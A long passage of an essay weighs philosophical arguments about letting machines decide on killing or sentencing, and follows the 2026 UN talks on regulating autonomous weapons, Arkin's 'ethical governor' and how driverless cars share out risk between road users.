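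Sharkey calls her forecast that robots will not soon become conscious or socially perceptive "a statement that cannot be proved". Her argument therefore supports a ban only until machines improve, and it has to be made separately for each job. Because it rests on competence, it would also disqualify many people. A magistrate who has no idea what matters morally in the cases before him is, by that standard, no more qualified than a machine with the same defect.

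### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that no improvement in engineering could remove. They offered two in a 2015 paper, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. John Danaher set out the one about rules on his blog, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015):

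1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that somebody could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

The claim that morality cannot be reduced to rules has serious support. The philosopher John McDowell argued that however subtle the code of conduct, "a mechanical application of the rules" would sometimes give an answer that seemed wrong. The Kosovo rule about a man who is "about to" endanger life shows why, since no list could cover everything that might count as being about to do so.

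Danaher rejects the other premise. Engineers can give a machine rules for learning from a large set of cases, without giving it any moral principles. What it learns may be as hard to write down as what a wise person knows. Language models learn in broadly this way, so the objection is much weaker against the machines people now build.

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues that even machines which infer their moral principles from examples cannot reproduce human moral reasoning, because of the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program and input, whether that program will ever stop running. But this theorem only rules out a method that works in every case, and doesn't prevent a machine from settling a particular one. Nobody has shown that human judges can do what the theorem rules out for programs, and judges still give rulings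 when they can't reach certainty in time.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's other objection would apply even to a machine that always reached the right verdict. A soldier should kill only for the right reasons, for example because the target is a combatant whom it is just to attack. A machine has no reasons of its own, because it lacks the attitudes, such as belief, needed to treat something as a reason. So a machine that kills the right person still fails to act as a soldier should. They compared it with a racist soldier who kills his targets because he hates them and a sociopathic one who kills without caring at all. Most of us would be appalled if an army recruited such men as a matter of policy, even if they never broke the laws of war.

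A machine is more like the sociopath than the racist, because it doesn't hate anybody. The example of the racist shows that bad reasons matter, but it doesn't settle whether missing reasons do. In *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, Young (2022) uses this difference between bad and missing reasons to argue against the objection. Ordinary soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons but may not, and Young thinks it morally preferable to send a weapon that can't act for the wrong ones. On his view, a concern with reasons favours human troops only if we imagine ideal troops.

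Requiring human attackers can also lead to more wrongful deaths. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow to read the battlefield and picks a wrong target 20% of the time. A weapon that cannot use moral reasons picks a wrong target 5% of the time. Choosing the soldier would mean fifteen more wrongful attacks in every hundred, purely so that the attacker could act on moral reasons.

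The objection has an awkward consequence for landmines too. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, without selecting its victims. If engineers gave it sensors so that it spared children, it would be selecting its victims without having the right reasons, and the objection would then apply to it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept this, but reply that the objection is only one consideration and that the smarter mine might still be better overall. They say the same of autonomous weapons. Their reason against using them would always remain, but it could be outweighed if the weapons made sufficiently fewer mistakes than soldiers do. It therefore supports a ban on machines killing people, but not one without exceptions.

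The argument holds permanently only if machines can never act for reasons, which Semler disputes. She imagines a sophisticated robot that has no felt experience. It believes that helping strangers is right, wants to do what is right, and helps a stranger because of this. It also adjusts to new facts, so if it is dividing money between two people and learns that one stole from the other, it changes the shares. Semler sees no good grounds to deny that this robot acts for moral reasons. It has never felt pain, but it can know that pain counts against an action. She doesn't claim that any existing system is like this.

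Semler's case depends on the robot having beliefs and desires. A machine could have a belief if a belief is whatever plays a certain role in guiding behaviour, but if more is required, a machine might never have one, however well it behaves. Philosophers were arguing about this long before anyone proposed autonomous weapons, and no battlefield trial could settle it. If Semler is right, the argument from reasons will stop supporting a ban once someone builds the kind of robot she describes.

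### Whose problem is it?

Robert Sparrow argued from responsibility in 2007, but *Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) gives a different reason for thinking that machines will never be moral. It starts with a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car crash. If Adam asks the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps easily that night.

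Sparrow expects readers to find Adam's behaviour shallow. Nobody would say this of Brian, another of his characters, who uses an app to calculate the interest on a mortgage. Sparrow's explanation is that anyone could do Brian's sum for him, but a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. The force of moral advice also depends partly on the life of the person giving it, so someone who once had to make Adam's choice can help him in a way that an app cannot. Sparrow concludes that engineers could at best build "a shallow simulacrum of ethics", whether they program the machine's principles or let it learn them.

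This is convincing about Adam, but its implications for a court are less clear. A sentencing decision isn't the judge's own problem in the way that Adam's father is Adam's problem. Courts often assign cases without regard to the judge's life story, and a defendant would have reason to complain if her sentence depended on it. Sparrow's example gives a good reason why a judge who has the job shouldn't quietly pass the decision to an app, but it doesn't by itself show that the state must give the job to a person.

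The rule allows machines to give advice, but Sparrow and Flenady (2025) question this in a later paper, *The Testimony Gap*. They argue that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Robert Brandom, a two-year-old walks into a room and confidently announces that the house is on fire. The child hasn't understood that he should now run, so he doesn't really mean what he says. They argue that machines cannot "stand behind their words" either, because nobody can hold them responsible. A machine's output therefore justifies a belief or an action only where some person accepts responsibility for it.

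That would rule out a bank acting on a score that nobody vouches for. But if the bank's managers vouched for the score, they could still let the machine decide. So this argument requires only that a human vouch for the machine's judgement, which is less than the judgement clause requires.

One might try to build a machine that can be held responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats the ability to interpret and respond to human blame as a design goal for military robots. Sparrow and Flenady would object that responsibility requires something that could feel remorse. We recognise remorse in faces and voices, and they doubt that any behaviour by a machine could show that its remorse was real. They admit that this part of their view is controversial.

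### Bearing the moral weight

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that robots should not make lethal decisions on the battlefield. Some of his reasons concern competence, and Sharkey quotes him saying that robots lack "human judgment, common sense, appreciation of the larger picture". But he also held that a human being should make the decision to kill and take responsibility for it, a requirement that even a more capable robot could not meet.

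The argument from dignity is that every human being has a worth that others must recognise when they decide whether he lives, and that a machine cannot recognise it. Someone killed by a machine's decision therefore dies without anybody having recognised his worth, and this wrongs him even if the attack was lawful and hit the right person. Tasioulas (2019), in *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 2017 UNESCO report that rejected autonomous weapons on this ground.

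An obvious reply is that bombs don't recognise anyone's worth either. A gun crew may know only the map reference of the men it is shelling. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins admit that critics have found it hard to explain why being killed by an autonomous weapon should be morally different from being killed by a person, and ask whether the usual objections apply equally to long-distance weapons that humans guide. Their admission carries some weight because two of them had helped to write the argument from right reasons.

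A defender can answer that a person chose to attack those men and the shell was only the means. That is a fair answer if somebody thought about the men, but a poor one if an officer signed a list of targets without reading it. A requirement that someone really consider each victim would rule out much killing by humans, while one that a signature could satisfy would be very weak. Sharkey herself, in a 2019 paper on autonomous weapons and dignity, warned critics not to rely on dignity alone, since other weapons violate it too. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow concedes that the case for autonomous targeting, at least in some restricted settings, is stronger than critics usually admit, though he still defends the intuition that something is wrong with it.

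The argument is stronger in peacetime, when the person deciding often has a duty to the person affected. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, writes mostly about judges and defendants, doctors and patients, and citizens who share a society, rather than about weapons. She relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called "recognition respect", the respect people are owed simply because they are human moral agents. In her view, someone facing a life sentence, or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, can be shown this respect only if a person bears the moral weight of the decision. That means endorsing the decision as one's own while understanding what it will do to this particular life. She argues that an AI system cannot do this, so leaving such decisions to one degrades people's dignity, even if human experts would agree with every decision it made.

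Susienka thinks something is missing even when everything goes right, so this objection differs from the responsibility gap, which concerns whom to blame when something goes wrong.

She also objects that machines judge people by statistics. "I deserve a judgment about my case", she writes, "not a report about people like me". The woman with a credit score of 590 could say the same. But this objection applies to human decisions too. An experienced judge also draws on other people's cases to predict what a defendant will do, and an AI system that reads a claimant's whole file examines her case more closely than a clerk who checks a cut-off.

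Officials can be as indifferent as machines. A judge may sentence his thirtieth defendant of the day without paying attention to her case, and it is hard to see how he shows her more respect than a computer would. On Susienka's account, though, she can reproach the judge because he owed her his attention and failed to give it, whereas she can't reproach the computer because it owed her nothing.

Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, builds on this distinction. In her view, it makes little more sense to say that a computer wronged someone than to say that a heart attack violated its victim's rights. Victims often need to tell somebody "you have wronged me", and they can't if computers make the decisions. She applies the argument only to "original" decisions, such as making a law, and not to "derivative" ones, such as a judge's, which carry out somebody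 else's rules. Her argument would therefore rule out machines writing the criminal code but might allow them to sentence people under it, which is the opposite of what most defenders of the judgement clause want.

Tasioulas would keep a human in the courtroom for the sake of mercy. The law often leaves a judge several justified sentences, and a merciful judge can choose the lightest, perhaps in the hope that the offender has repented. He describes this as a kind of gift from one person to another. A machine could be set to choose the lightest sentence too, but that would not be a gift. However, human discretion also allows judges to be harsh, so one offender can get a longer sentence than another for the same crime. Tasioulas acknowledges that some people value consistency above all else. He finds it understandable to keep the human element in sentencing even if sentences become less sound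 overall, whereas in diagnosing cancer it may not matter at all.

An innocent defendant might see this differently. If a human judge agonised over her case and convicted her when a machine would have acquitted her, she could reasonably feel that the acquittal would have respected her more. Susienka doesn't deny that a machine may sometimes be the best option overall, but she asks people who choose it to be honest about what they are giving up. She thinks they always give something up, because even a machine that could bear moral weight would not have the obligations that people have to one another. This gives her a permanent reason against machine judges, though other reasons can sometimes outweigh it.

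Her remaining argument concerns the people who delegate decisions. Judges who must impose a punishment themselves have to keep asking whether it is just, and she fears that a society that automates this work will stop asking. Following the philosopher John Dewey, she adds that democracy needs citizens who feel responsible for how their society acts. This is a reason to limit how much people delegate, but only a weak reason against delegating any particular decision, since nobody loses the habit of judgement because of one automated case.

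### Judges who could be judged

In 2019 the American legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson proposed a defence of human judgement that would still hold once machines had become more accurate than people. They argued that in a democracy, those who judge others should be liable to judgement themselves, so that the two sides could in principle change places. A juror can look at the defendant and think that she herself might have been in the dock. No one can put a machine on trial or send it to prison, so they concluded that a machine shouldn't judge people, however good its verdicts are.

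Tasioulas makes a related point, that a solidarity and reciprocity between human beings disappears when a fully automated system decides. Susienka thinks compassion depends on shared vulnerability. But an argument from compassion would no longer apply if a machine became compassionate. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument would still apply, because it depends on the machine's position in society and not on what goes on inside it. Of all these arguments, theirs gives the clearest support for a permanent ban on machine judges.

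But many human judges can't change places with the people they judge. An adult who sentences a fourteen-year-old will never again be a juvenile defendant, and a wealthy judge is very unlikely to face eviction or a charge of stealing food. A defender of the argument can say that equal liability under the law is enough, since the judge would be tried if she stole. But citizens who vote to introduce machine judges are equally liable in that sense, because the machine would try them too. The defender then has to insist that whoever reaches the verdict must be liable, not just those who set up the system. That may be right, but it is close to what the argument was supposed to prove.

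Reciprocity also gives little support to a ban on machines killing people, because enemy soldiers are not fellow citizens who govern themselves together. They have a kind of reciprocity in that they can kill one another, but a drone pilot on another continent is usually beyond the reach of the people he kills. An argument that required soldiers to share the danger would therefore count against the drone pilot as well as autonomous weapons.

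### A right to a human decision

Some of these arguments lead to a proposed moral right to a human decision. Susienka holds that people have this right in at least some high-stakes cases, probably those involving their liberty, health and relationships, and wants the public to settle exactly where it applies. She names John Tasioulas and the legal scholar Aziz Huq as earlier advocates, but Huq's 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision* argues mostly against a general right. He considered several possible justifications, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and found that none would support such a right. He preferred a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, which would protect people only from bad machines.

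Huq's alternative addresses objections about error or bias, but not Susienka's objection, which applies even when the machine is accurate. They therefore disagree about whether a person has an interest in who decides, apart from any interest in what the decision is.

Tasioulas finds such an interest in the experience of job applicants. He cites a newspaper interview with Harry, a 24-year-old who was taking four or five automated tests a week for retail jobs and was often rejected instantly. Some providers delay the rejection email, presumably so that applicants will think a person spent time on them. Tasioulas suggests that human recruiters might read a random sample of applications, so that the process isn't wholly automated. This would help the employer monitor the system, but it would help Harry only if his application happened to be in the sample, whereas a right to a human decision would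 have to belong to each applicant.

Such a right would also differ from the judgement clause because people can usually waive their rights. Susienka would let someone choose an AI judge, and she mentions people whose own country's courts have been biased against them. The judgement clause would refuse them that choice. But a waiver means little if the state makes the human option miserable. A defendant waiting in jail would probably choose a machine that could hear the case tomorrow over a human judge who could hear it in six months.

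In war, nobody asks the people in the line of fire whether they would waive a right to have a human decide. A soldier who might be the target could claim that he never waived it. But if autonomous weapons made the wrong choice 5% of the time and soldiers 20%, a civilian living near the front would have a strong reason to waive it.

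## Weapons that select their own targets

Danaher's error rates in that comparison are hypothetical, and a real weapon wouldn't have a single fixed rate. How often it attacks the wrong person depends on how it recognises a target and on where a commander sends it.

### From activation to attack

Most autonomous weapons attack in four steps. A person activates the weapon, for example by arming it or launching it towards an area. Its sensors then take readings, as crude as the pressure on a plate or as detailed as video. A computer or a simple mechanism compares the readings with a target profile, a description of what to attack in terms the sensors can detect. If the match is close enough, the weapon fires, dives or explodes.

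Before this happens, engineers decide how close a match has to be, and a commander decides which profile to load, where to send the weapon and how long it may search. After activation, nobody chooses the particular target. Much like the bank managers who set a cut-off of 600, an officer who launches a munition to hunt tanks in a valley sets a policy that the machine applies to whatever it finds.

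A profile can describe only what sensors pick up, but the laws of war also depend on facts that have no fixed appearance. They protect civilians, as well as soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding his sheep, or a soldier about to throw the rifle down.

A weapon's surroundings can affect how often it picks the wrong target as much as its software does. Suppose a munition recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 5% of other vehicles for tanks. On a battlefield with 20 tanks and 20 other vehicles, it will identify about 19 tanks correctly and mistake about one other vehicle for a tank. Near a town with 20 tanks and 400 other vehicles, it will still identify about 19 tanks, but it will also mistake about 20 other vehicles for tanks, so more than half of its possible targets will be wrong. The only difference is the area the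 commander chose, which is why proposals for regulating these weapons focus so much on where and for how long they may operate.

### Mines, guns and drones

Existing weapons differ greatly in how early human choice ends. With an anti-personnel landmine, it ends when a soldier arms the mine, possibly decades before anybody steps on it. A certain weight on a plate triggers the mine, so a child may set it off as well as an infantryman. Some naval mines come closer to selecting a target, because they compare a passing ship's noise and magnetic field with stored signatures and let ships that don't match go by.

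Warships carry guns such as the American Phalanx to shoot down incoming missiles. The gun's radar searches the sky, its computer calculates from an object's speed and heading whether it threatens the ship, and in automatic mode the gun opens fire if it does. A sailor switches that mode on and can switch it off, but nobody approves each burst because a missile may arrive within seconds. Few people object, because the targets are missiles, but such a system can still kill people if it misidentifies a target. In 2003, American Patriot batteries, which protect troops on land against missiles, mistook a British jet and an American one for missiles over Iraq and shot them down, killing three airmen.

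A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to hit, then dives into the target. With many models, an operator watches the video and picks the target. Israel's Harpy, built to destroy air defences, doesn't need an operator to do this because it homes in on radar signals that fit its target profile. The launch crew chooses the area, and anyone who switches on a matching radar there becomes a target.

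In Ukraine, radio jamming has encouraged a different design. A pilot flies a small drone by video link and marks a vehicle or a person on the screen, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch even if the link fails. The pilot has chosen the target, and human choice ends only seconds before impact. But a software update might let the same drone look for another vehicle when it loses the first one. It would then be selecting its own target, though nobody could tell by looking at it.

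### Drawing the line

Noah Tan complained in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The most serious attempt at an agreed definition comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. At its members' request, a group of government experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons.

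A draft of the group's text, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defined an autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon fits this definition even if an operator set the parameters of its targets, so an army can't avoid the definition by pointing to the officer who loaded the profile. This answers Greene's worry, at least for weapons, because a weapon counts as autonomous even when a human has delegated the choice to it.

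The group changed the wording before adopting a final version in September 2026, and its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained on the record how to read it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said the test is what a system can do. The group had considered using a weapon's purpose or primary function instead, but did not adopt the idea. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves, from a class of targets within which the system decides what to attack. A weapon counts as autonomous if it picks targets within a class, but apparently not if people send it against a formation they have identified.

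On this reading the Harpy is an autonomous weapon. A drone that can only follow the vehicle its pilot marked is not, but it becomes one with the software update. The exception for specific groups is more troubling. Suppose an officer sees a column of thirty lorries and sends ten drones against it. He has identified the group, but the drones choose which ten lorries to hit, and one of those may be carrying wounded soldiers. The experts' definition may not cover this attack, but the lethal clause would probably forbid it, because nobody decided that the people in that lorry should die.

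### Three ways of writing the lethal clause

Of the official proposals, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposal is the closest to the lethal clause. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two bans, along with limits on all other autonomous weapons. The first ban, already in the experts' draft, covers the use of weapons whose effects commanders cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The second, which the ICRC wanted to add, covers autonomous weapons that people set off by their "presence, proximity or contact" or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The quoted words also appear in the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

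Under the ICRC's proposal, armies could use the remaining autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other things become military objectives because of how people use them, and that use can change. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon whose target profile includes the bus might strike it after the soldiers have got off, whereas a tank is very unlikely to become a civilian vehicle.

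The ICRC gives two practical reasons for protecting people from these weapons. First, it finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of unlawfully attacking civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. Second, it expects that such weapons, once they exist, could end up with police forces, armed groups and criminals. Better recognition of surrender would weaken the first reason but not the second. The proposed ban would apply "in all circumstances", which is easier to justify by the second reason. Someone who objects to machine killing because of human dignity would want the ban however well the machines performed.

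Even so, the ICRC's version permits some attacks on crewed tanks that the lethal clause seems to forbid. The ICRC's ban depends on what the weapon is designed to detect, so a munition may destroy a tank and kill the three or four people usually inside, as long as its target profile describes armour and not a human shape. A defender of the ICRC could say that the machine decides only to destroy a vehicle. But everyone involved knows that the crew will probably die, and a tank crew can try to surrender too. Leo XIV's ban on entrusting lethal decisions to machines contains no exception for people in vehicles.

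The experts' text is much weaker. It has no separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and it ties human judgement and control to compliance with the law instead of requiring a human decision to kill. The December 2025 draft did include fairly specific measures for that judgement and control. Under it, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, and keep it from significantly changing its mission without human intervention.

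The final version lost several safeguards, though not all in the same way. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the talks, the chair explains that he removed one paragraph himself before the last day of negotiations. It would have committed states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties.

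The United States and Russia demanded the later cuts. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the text lost its reference to ethical considerations, its references to design and development, and its requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The final text also refers only to the laws of war, where earlier drafts referred to international law in general. That matters outside battle, where human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, adds that the two delegations deleted a provision requiring humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. The provision could also have applied to systems that only recommend targets, such as Israel's Lavender.

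Human Rights Watch still considers the final text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations because it defines the weapons, requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. Governments disagree on how much the requirement for human control and judgement adds. Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that "control" and "human judgment" set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control over a weapon.

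The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define the appropriate level, and a commander can exercise such judgement by deciding to launch a weapon, without judging any particular target. It therefore doesn't forbid machines from selecting people as targets. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Human-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks are exempt from this review, but only if they target objects.

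The 2023 revision may not last much longer. Tan Jingjing (2026) writes in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua based on the same Washington Post investigation, that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update within 90 days. By late September the 2023 text was still the latest public version. Tan also notes that several of the directive's provisions resemble ones that American diplomats helped to delete in Geneva. Perhaps the Pentagon accepts such limits as long as it can change them itself. If so, the directive is useful guidance for American officers but a poor substitute for a prohibition.

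Four examples show how far apart these texts are.

| Weapon | Lethal clause, read strictly | ICRC proposal | Experts' final text | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks soldiers | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if its use complies with the laws of war | Allowed if senior officials approve |
| Munition that finds and attacks crewed tanks | Forbidden | Allowed within limits | Allowed if its use complies with the laws of war | Allowed if senior officials approve |
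| Ship's gun that fires at missiles | Allowed | Allowed within limits | Allowed if its use complies with the laws of war | Allowed, normally without senior review |
| Drone that can only follow a vehicle its pilot chose | Allowed | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Allowed, normally without senior review |

### The Seventh Review Conference

The experts' text had no legal force. At their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, the CCW's members had to decide whether to turn it into a treaty.

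Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. According to Jurist, a legal news site, most participating governments held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion without a clear aim would not settle the remaining disputes.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons and raised procedural objections. Its delegate had told a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that Russia saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. He agreed that humans should control these weapons but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods, so a rule on those terms would not commit states to anything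 very definite.

Human Rights Watch reported in September that 76 states backed negotiating a treaty, and that these included 70 voting members of the convention, more than half of its voting membership. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. A government open to talks may well refuse to sign the resulting treaty, so 98 is probably an upper limit on support.

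The CCW works by consensus, so one determined state can block a decision even if most others support it. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes what followed from the perspective of someone who wanted a treaty. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 began the week with majority support, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, delegations had put all the proposal's operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

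The treaty's supporters then made concessions overnight from Friday to Saturday. By about two in the morning, their draft no longer specified whether the result would be binding, but it still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

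The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold thinks the result lets either the United States or Russia veto any later move towards binding rules within the CCW.

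The experts can still write prohibitions into their next draft, and they now have an agreed definition to work with. But nothing in the decision makes the objecting states more likely to accept a ban in 2028 than they were in 2026.

Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as willing governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty needs no Russian or American consent, but it doesn't bind states that stay out. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and five European countries that border Russia have recently left it. Governments would feel the same pressure to leave a ban on autonomous weapons if they thought obeying it might lose them a war.

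### Could machines obey the laws of war better?

Russia's delegate also claimed that autonomous weapons have large advantages that could significantly reduce the harm they do. One can doubt his government's motives, but the roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, made a careful argument of this kind years earlier in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009).

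Arkin argued that robots might eventually break the laws of war less often than human soldiers do, though he didn't claim they would be perfect. He started from how soldiers behave. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians.

Arkin gave several reasons for expecting this. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target, even if waiting means the enemy destroys it. It doesn't shoot out of fear or revenge. It may also be less likely than a person to dismiss information that contradicts expectations. On this last point, Arkin mentioned the American cruiser Vincennes, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking warplane in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board.

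Arkin's "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed, was meant to turn these advantages into reliable behaviour. It checks a possible attack against prohibitions, such as those protecting certain buildings, and against mission orders that require attacks on certain targets. The robot may fire only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one order requires it. The governor then searches for a weapon and firing position that would keep harm to civilians within what the target's military value allows, and blocks the attack if it finds none.

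In one of Arkin's simulations, based on a real incident in Afghanistan, a drone detects a group of fighters gathered in a cemetery. They are legitimate targets, but the rules of engagement forbid attacks there, so the governor blocks the strike. The example favours the design because a cemetery has boundaries that people can map in advance.

Many rules of engagement are not like this, as Matthias objected, and the governor can't do the interpreting the Kosovo rule requires. It can reliably block attacks on people who are no threat only if another part of the robot has already identified that the man reaching into his coat wants his identity card. If that part gets it wrong, the governor will approve the killing even though it has checked every constraint correctly.

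Obeying the constraints also isn't the same as acting ethically, because the army that uses the robot writes many of them. A government that wanted to clear a village could loosen the rules of engagement, and the governor would enforce the looser rules just as strictly. Soldiers sometimes refuse such orders, but they also sometimes commit massacres that nobody ordered, which a governor might well prevent. Which of these matters more depends on the army, and Arkin's survey measured only misconduct that nobody ordered.

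Arkin's comparison between robots and frightened soldiers has a further weakness. Much of the robot's advantage comes from having no life to lose, but the pilot of a remotely controlled drone isn't risking his life either. He can wait for a better view, even if the enemy may shoot the drone down. To show that the robot should decide whether to fire, Arkin would need to show that it does better than this pilot, who may be tired or angry but doesn't have to fire in self-defence. The robot may have an advantage when jamming cuts the pilot's link to the drone or an attack leaves no time to consult him. Armies also want autonomous weapons most in these situations.

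Arkin's argument is strongest for targets that sensors can identify reliably in places with few civilians, such as missiles approaching a ship. A ban on machines killing people would mostly allow such uses. Arkin's simulations don't show that a robot could tell a fighter from a frightened civilian in a crowded street, and he supported a moratorium on using weapons that select their own targets until they could meet international standards.

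An army could also get part of the benefit without letting a machine choose whom to kill. It could fit a governor to weapons that people fire, so that a pilot picks the target and the software blocks the shot if the target is a hospital. The lethal clause permits this because it only forbids machines from deciding that someone should die, not from preventing a killing. The governor would still make mistakes, and some soldiers would die because it blocked a justified shot. But it would guard against some of the atrocities Arkin worried about, and a person would still have to decide on every attack.

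## Life and death decisions outside war

An army that fires at a soldier intends to kill or at least disable him. Hospitals and carmakers don't intend to harm anyone, but their machines also affect who lives. Some versions of the rule, including UNESCO's and Leo XIV's, seem to cover these machines, though it isn't obvious what counts as deciding to end a life when no one intends a death.

### Killing, letting die and distributing risk

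Philippa Foot, a British philosopher, compared several life and death decisions in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two tracks, one with five men working on it and the other with one. A doctor can give all of a scarce drug to one patient or a fifth of it to each of five others. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and the doctor should save the five. Hardly anyone thinks a doctor may kill a healthy person to make a serum from his body, even to save five lives.

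Foot argued that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The tram driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few people as possible. The doctor with the drug kills nobody, but he can't help everyone, so he has to let someone die. Making the serum means killing one person to help others, which breaks the stricter duty.

Neither the driver nor the doctor with the drug is aiming at a death, since both would be glad if everyone survived. If deciding to end a life means aiming at a death, the lethal clause would allow a machine to do either job, but if settling which person dies is enough, the clause forbids both.

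Many decisions change people's chances of dying without determining who will die. A council that raises a speed limit can expect more deaths on the road, but it can't say whose, because the risk rises slightly for everyone who uses it. Machines have distributed risk like this for decades. When American carmakers first fitted airbags widely, the rules required the bags to protect an unbelted man of average size, so they inflated with enough force to kill a child. The US road safety agency estimated that frontal airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, although they saved thousands of others. A sensor triggered each airbag without a person's approval, but few people would say that the sensor had decided to kill someone.

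### How a car shares out danger

Driverless cars very rarely have to choose whom to hit, as the tram driver does, though people arguing about them often imagine a car with failed brakes facing that choice. It arises only in the unlikely event that the car can't stop but can still take either of two paths, someone is likely to die on each, and the car has detected all this. A car that detects the danger early enough to predict these outcomes has usually had time to slow down. If the danger appears suddenly, the car probably lacks the information to compare the victims. Braking hard is usually the best response anyway, because slower crashes are less deadly and swerving uses grip that the tyres need for braking.

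But the same car divides small risks between people all day. Suppose it comes up behind a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. It can pass close to the cyclist, move half a metre towards the middle of the road, or wait until the other car has gone. The invented figures below show the average number of deaths if a fleet of cars meets this situation 100 million times.

| What the cars do | Cyclists killed | Car occupants killed | Total |
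|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Move towards the middle | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The chance of a death on any one occasion is at most five in 100 million, so nobody on the road would notice the difference. Across the fleet, moving towards the middle saves three cyclists, but one more car occupant dies. Waiting saves two more lives than moving over, but if each wait lasts 20 seconds, the cars will spend about 63 years behind bicycles. Somebody at the company has to decide whether the lives saved justify the delay, unless the software copies its road position from recordings of human drivers, in which case perhaps nobody decides.

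The company's setting for how its self-driving cars move over largely determines how many cyclists and how many car occupants will die over the years, but not which ones. When one of those cars moves over, it is not deciding that anyone will die.

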